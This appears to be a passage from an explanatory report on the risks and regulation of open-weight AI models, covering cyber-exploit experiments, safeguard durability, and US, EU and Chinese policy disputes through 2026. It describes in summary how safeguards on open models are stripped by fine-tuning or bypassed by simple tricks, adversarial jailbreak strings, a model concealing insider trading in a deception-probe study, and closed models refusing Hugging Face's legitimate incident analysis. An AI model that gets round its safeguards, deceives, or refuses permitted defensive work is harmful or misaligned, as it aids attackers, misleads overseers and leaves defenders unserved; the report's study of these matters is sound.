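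1. Identify the threat. Here, attackers use an open model to search programs for flaws they can exploit.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automatic tools, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes.
3. Examine the existing defences. Software companies run the same tools on their own code and repair what they find.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 there was little sign that they had made such attacks more successful.
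5. Ask how easily people can defend themselves against any new risk. Defenders can search for flaws with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Better models, or defenders who respond slowly, could change the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk in this example to be low. They also concluded that research on misuse, including biological misuse, was not yet good enough to measure how much risk open models add.

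In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, repairs that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the repairs to the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Once a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could read files and steal passwords. Security experts already knew about the delay between publishing a repair and delivering it, and a skilled person could exploit it without AI. The model makes such attacks cheaper and greatly increases the number of possible attackers. Publishing a repair, which counts as a defence in step three, can now help the attacker. Mozilla could reduce the danger by delivering repairs sooner.

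Real attacks are harder to interpret than experiments. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. But defenders disclose vulnerabilities too, and people find them with closed models as well as open ones, so it is unclear from the wave what open weights contributed. Hugging Face's use of an open model, GLM-5.2, against OpenAI's agents is also hard to interpret. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believes the systems that stopped that attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a criminal gang can.

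A more basic objection is that comparing each model only with its latest rival can hide a growing risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warns that small increases in risk can add up even when each release looks acceptable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a disastrous attack is 1%, and that each new open model raises it by a tenth of its current level. The first developer adds 0.1 percentage points and can truthfully call that small. After ten releases the chance is about 2.6%, although no developer has raised it by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Comparing each model with a baseline from a fixed date as well would expose the trend, but it would not settle who is responsible or how much of the increase would have happened without open models.

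### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to make the larger one, with 117 billion weights, as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how they trained one version on biological tasks with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges in which it could write and run code. This is a more realistic test than asking the original model dangerous questions, because a capable attacker would also alter the model.

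OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with both closed and open models. It remained weaker in both fields than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models such as DeepSeek-R1, but it was not far ahead of them. OpenAI decided that it could release gpt-oss.

OpenAI was assessing its own product, although it had outside experts review the method. The tests also used the training methods and tools of mid-2025. Later attackers will have better ones, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people were downloading the larger model more than 3 million times a month.

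### How far open models trail closed ones

Evidence that an open model was harmlessly behind its rivals in 2025 is of little use in judging the models of late 2026, so several groups keep measuring the gap. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it using an index of general ability. The best open model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a publicly available closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

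The gap in cybersecurity appears to be wider. In October 2026, Barry, writing for the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch measured GLM-5.3 because Moonshot did not publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights until 4 November, so the two estimates differ partly because they cover different models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

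Britain's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills with 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-protected company. A long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with the closed models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as a closed model from four months earlier.

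The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth.

An open model several months behind the best closed ones can still add a good deal of danger if criminals could not use the closed ones. The proper baseline is what attackers could already get a model to do for them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build such attacks too. In the paper's simulations,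 simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against protected Claude models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier open models.

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Several months help more against hacking than against a biological weapon, given Amodei's point about vaccines.

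### Safeguards meant to last

People with enough skill can remove the safety training from an open model and share the result with people who lack that skill. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prevent this by training the model to withstand simulated attempts. They reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested this method and one other, and found that small changes in the test conditions could defeat the protection. This matters because an attacker can try many variations and needs only one to work.

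Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with earlier protections, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but also removed many harmless documents. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so the method is less effective when a model can search the web.

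Filtering training data does not always work. Wallace and colleagues found one form of it ineffective on gpt-oss. Removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic, and hacking is especially difficult to filter out because it overlaps with ordinary programming and with defence. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models.

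If safeguards do not last, the decision to release matters more. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for that decision in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, on behalf of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI. They want developers to judge a model by what a well-equipped attacker could make it do, and to set stricter limits than for a closed model with the same abilities. A model in the green zone can be released openly, one in the yellow zone needs staged or restricted release, and one in the red zone stays unpublished while the developer re-evaluates it. Models more capable than the best closed ones need the most testing and an outside audit, while those well below that level need much less. Tse, Galeev and colleagues leave out the danger of people losing control of AI because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

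Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of their approach. Z.ai let selected security partners test the model first and published the weights only after its evaluations. The delay gave defenders some time, but Anthropic's tests showed that the model lacked durable safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. In publishing the weights, the company bet, as LeCun would, that defenders will make better use of that skill than attackers.

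### Research that needs the weights

Access to a model's weights lets people study how it works as well as remove its safeguards. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity inside Meta's Llama 3.3 model, which has 70 billion weights, during honest and deceptive answers. They trained a simple detector, called a probe, to tell the two apart, then tested it on new situations, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive answers. Outsiders could not have done this through an ordinary API, which returns a model's text but not its internal activity. The researchers considered the method promising but not yet a reliable defence.

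Seger and colleagues would give such researchers supervised access to closed models instead. That could work for an approved project, but the developer would decide who gets access and might prefer to exclude its critics. They also cite a 2023 study that shows a danger of open access. Researchers used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that made models obey harmful requests, and the strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The study revealed a serious weakness to closed developers and to anyone who wanted to exploit it.

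Much of this research does not require the most powerful model available. Llama 3.3 was well short of the frontier and small enough for an outside laboratory to study, so the research argument for open release is stronger for models like it than for a company's best model. But some behaviour appears only in larger models, as EleutherAI has pointed out, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with letting independent safety researchers examine a model close to the frontier.

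## Fights over regulation, from the EU AI Act to the 2026 letter on open weights

Legislators began writing rules for the most capable AI models in 2023, when they had little evidence about the effects of open release. They mostly used the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of danger. Many of the duties they proposed, such as reporting incidents or shutting a model down, depend on the developer still controlling the model, so developers who publish weights would have had the most trouble meeting them.

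### Mistral and the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 mainly to regulate uses of AI, such as in hiring or policing. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to regulate the models themselves. Its draft of June 2023 would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them in an EU database before release, whether or not the weights were open.

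Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, became the best-known opponent of these duties. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that safety law should cover the products people use, not the general models underneath them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was now an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, also advocated for the company. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed replacing the binding duties with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France hoped for a European rival to OpenAI and feared that the rules would prevent one.

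Negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December. Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers must also write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless they release the weights under a free and open-source licence. This exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. In 2025 the Commission added that a licence that limits the number of users does not qualify as open source, so Llama could not have used the exemption anyway.

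Mistral and its allies won relief for smaller models but not for the largest ones. A developer who publishes a model above the limit has to do nearly all the required work before release. In February 2024 Mistral offered its best model only through an API and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament complained that a campaign for a European open-source champion had also helped a large American company. When the duties took effect in August 2025, Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code for meeting them. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law.

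### Biden's order and the decision to monitor

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about the training, the results of safety tests and how they protected the weights. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order did not restrict the publication of weights. No known model had reached the general threshold when Andreessen Horowitz and its allies protested on behalf of small companies.

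The order also asked the Commerce Department what to do about open weights. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, received more than 300 public comments and reported in July 2024. The NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on the open models of the time or to rule out restrictions on later ones. It advised the government to collect evidence on marginal risk, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. Open-model advocates welcomed the report. The NTIA's approach has a weakness, because evidence about a published model can change only the decision about the next one. Monitoring therefore works only if the government tests models before their release.

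President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A week earlier the Commerce Department had issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, with an exemption for published weights. The new administration dropped that rule in May.

### California's SB 1047

Open-model advocates fought hardest against SB 1047, a California bill introduced in February 2024 by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and an early amendment narrowed it to those that also cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or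 at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

Advocates objected mainly to two of these duties. The first version required developers to be able to shut down their models, which seemed to make open release impossible, because nobody can shut down a model that strangers have downloaded. Developers also had to guard against harm from versions that other people had modified. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist with a start-up funded by Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that this would make developers hold back their models and deprive universities of them. Meta, LeCun and Mozilla also opposed the bill, as did OpenAI, which preferred a federal law.

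Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty would apply only to copies the developer controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would become responsible for the result. He also dropped a proposed state regulator and, after suggestions from Anthropic, most penalties for developers whose models had not yet caused harm. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill.

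The amendments resolved the shutdown objection but only part of the objection about modified versions. A criminal can remove a model's safeguards for a few hundred dollars, far below $10 million, so Meta would still have had to consider that risk before releasing a covered model. Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care and that a company should think about foreseeable misuse of such a powerful product. That is fair, but if durable safeguards do not exist, reasonable care could sometimes mean not publishing the weights.

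The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that a law based on models' size and cost could miss smaller dangerous ones and ignored where people used models. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. It requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The law has no shutdown requirement and does not ban the release of risky models, so a company that publishes weights can comply by disclosing its precautions.

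### DeepSeek, Qwen and the return of OpenAI

Until 2025, American politicians worried mostly that open release would hand American technology to China. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a tool on an old Llama model. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that worked through problems step by step almost as well as OpenAI's best. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Alibaba's Qwen models also spread, and by April the company counted more than 100,000 models derived from them. Advocates of open release could now argue that if American companies kept their models closed, the world would build on Chinese ones.

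Some in Congress drew the opposite conclusion. In April the House committee on competition with China called DeepSeek's website and app a channel for collecting Americans' data, according to CyberScoop, and wanted tighter export controls. The charge about data doesn't apply to companies that download R1 and run it on their own servers, because they send DeepSeek no data.

Sam Altman wrote on Reddit on 31 January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a new strategy. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new strategy was not the company's top priority. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan supported open models on competitive grounds, saying they had "geostrategic value" because they could become worldwide standards in business and research. The plan left the choice of open or closed release to developers, promised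 researchers and start-ups better access to computing power, and told federal testers to check Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda.

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models two weeks later, after the worst-case tests described earlier. Altman presented them as a free American foundation, based on democratic values, for others to build on. The models also gave customers who wanted to run a model themselves a reason to stay with OpenAI, which kept its strongest models closed.

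### July 2026: Kimi K3 and the letter

In July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price. American companies were already switching to Chinese models to save money, and Cooper (2026), in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, reported on 8 July that the government wanted to limit this. The White House accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Mike Masnick, in the technology blog Techdirt (2026), doubted the accusation because Fable 5 had been available only briefly and Anthropic had switched it off for part of that time. Bessent also wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out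 that there were no detailed safety standards for American models yet.

The break-in at Hugging Face that month gave advocates a practical example. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse records of the attack because the material looked dangerous. Hugging Face turned instead to the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which it could run itself. The closed models' safeguards had hindered the victim because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. Closed developers could fix much of this by giving approved defenders a less restricted version, but a company under attack may not have time to apply for approval.

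On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter organised by Nvidia. The letter compared open weights to the open-source software that runs most of the internet. It argued that open models let organisations use AI without paying for the most advanced model every time, create competition among developers, chipmakers and cloud companies, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure".

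The signers admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of released models and nobody can easily trace or reverse the changes people make. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people looking for weaknesses will find more of them. The letter offers no measurements to show that these benefits outweigh the dangers. The signers asked the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They distinguished ordinary distillation, which developers use to improve and test models, from unlawful extraction, for which they wanted targeted legal remedies.

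Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, only days after OpenAI had been warning officials about powerful open-weight models. The final list has more than 250 names, including Mozilla, EleutherAI, Andreessen Horowitz and DoorDash, a food-delivery company that uses Chinese models. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, pointed out that Nvidia would gain both chip sales and customers too small to design their own chips. He is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, and he counted academics like himself among the interested parties because their research depends on open models.

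He also pointed out that keeping open models legal does not by itself ensure that anyone will keep paying to make them, a problem the signers had passed over. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity that train a large model. If Chinese developers do rely on distillation, the closed companies are paying part of that bill for their open competitors.

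### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign. Amodei explained why in a post for Anthropic on 27 July, repeating that he did not want a ban. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. That danger does not depend on whether such a government publishes its models, and the worst model might be one it trained in secret. His second fear was misuse, and he thought open models could carry more risk of it.

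Instead he proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests. He argued that China cannot make enough chips of its own to overtake American developers, and that distillation had brought Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. The tests would check all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment dangers. He conceded that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. Without that agreement, an American law could delay an American release while Chinese developers published a similar model.

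Amodei also disagreed with the signers about defence, and thought it "at least as likely" that broad access would help attackers more. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that software defenders need the better model first, because attackers with an equal one can do great damage before the defenders finish their repairs. Open release can at most give both sides equal models. His argument supports early access of the kind Anthropic gave defenders with Mythos, but Hugging Face's experience shows what happens to a defender left out by the closed companies.

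Masnick suspected that Amodei was asking the government to ban the conditions that make good open models possible. He argued that if tests detect dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, action against distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also worried that mandatory tests would turn into paperwork that only the largest companies could afford.

His point about distillation is right about misuse, but it leaves out Amodei's main reason, which is to slow the Chinese state. They disagree about whether that goal is worth the loss of cheap models. Amodei's exemption for weaker models answers part of the worry about cost, but a small company that publishes a very capable model would still have to pay. The Next Web observed that Anthropic, as the alleged victim of Moonshot's distillation, had a more direct commercial grievance than anyone else in the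 dispute, but that this did not make its safety argument wrong.

### Exemptions for American models, pressure on Chinese ones

The administration sided with American open-model developers. On 4 August officials showed AI companies a framework for testing powerful models before release, under an executive order that Trump had signed in June. The framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and submission is voluntary. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that open models from American companies such as Nvidia are exempt. Companies still considered it risky to skip the review. According to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, open models could still face review if their abilities increase sharply. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models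 remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework in September, so outsiders could not check its exact terms.

The exemption made some sense while American open models were well behind the closed ones. As a general rule it is backwards, because the government would test models that their developers can still correct but not those that nobody can recall. It is also far from the NTIA's plan, which depended on the government gathering evidence about open models in particular.

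Bessent told Congress in September that the United States needed more open models of its own to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The government did not impose the sanctions he had floated. By mid-October it had neither banned Chinese open models generally nor added their developers to its export blacklist over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Z.ai was already on that list. Meanwhile, Anthropic made distillation harder through technical measures, such as preventing users from editing the conversation history to draw out the model's reasoning.

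In November, officials considered making American companies disclose on their websites any use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, went further on 20 November. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), compares Chinese models to the cheap Huawei network equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They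 also want companies to keep a list of the AI components in their products. They accept that American companies need open models, and they want the country to build its own.

The companies they investigated use Chinese models extensively. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). This differs greatly from buying Huawei equipment, because both companies pay the Chinese developers nothing for at least some of these models, and Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months, but said it could replace most of the others more easily.

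The comparison with Huawei is strongest for hidden flaws. A model can carry biases or security weaknesses that ordinary tests miss, and people can rename and adapt it until nobody knows its origin. The comparison is weaker for dependence. If the developer changes the licence for later versions, a company would lose access to the next, better model but could keep using the copy it has.

The chairmen's most alarming example is from South Korea, where an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several large banks in early autumn. If the public reports they rely on are correct, this is the sort of harm critics of open weights have long predicted. But a rule about what American companies may use would not have stopped the attacker. In July, Amodei had raised the same objection to a ban.

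China may restrict access to its open-weight models before the United States restricts their use. Xi Jinping called in July for openness as well as security and control, and Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not decided how to balance them. The House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, American companies that rely on free Chinese models would need a domestic replacement, which the chairmen say does not yet exist at a comparable price and quality.
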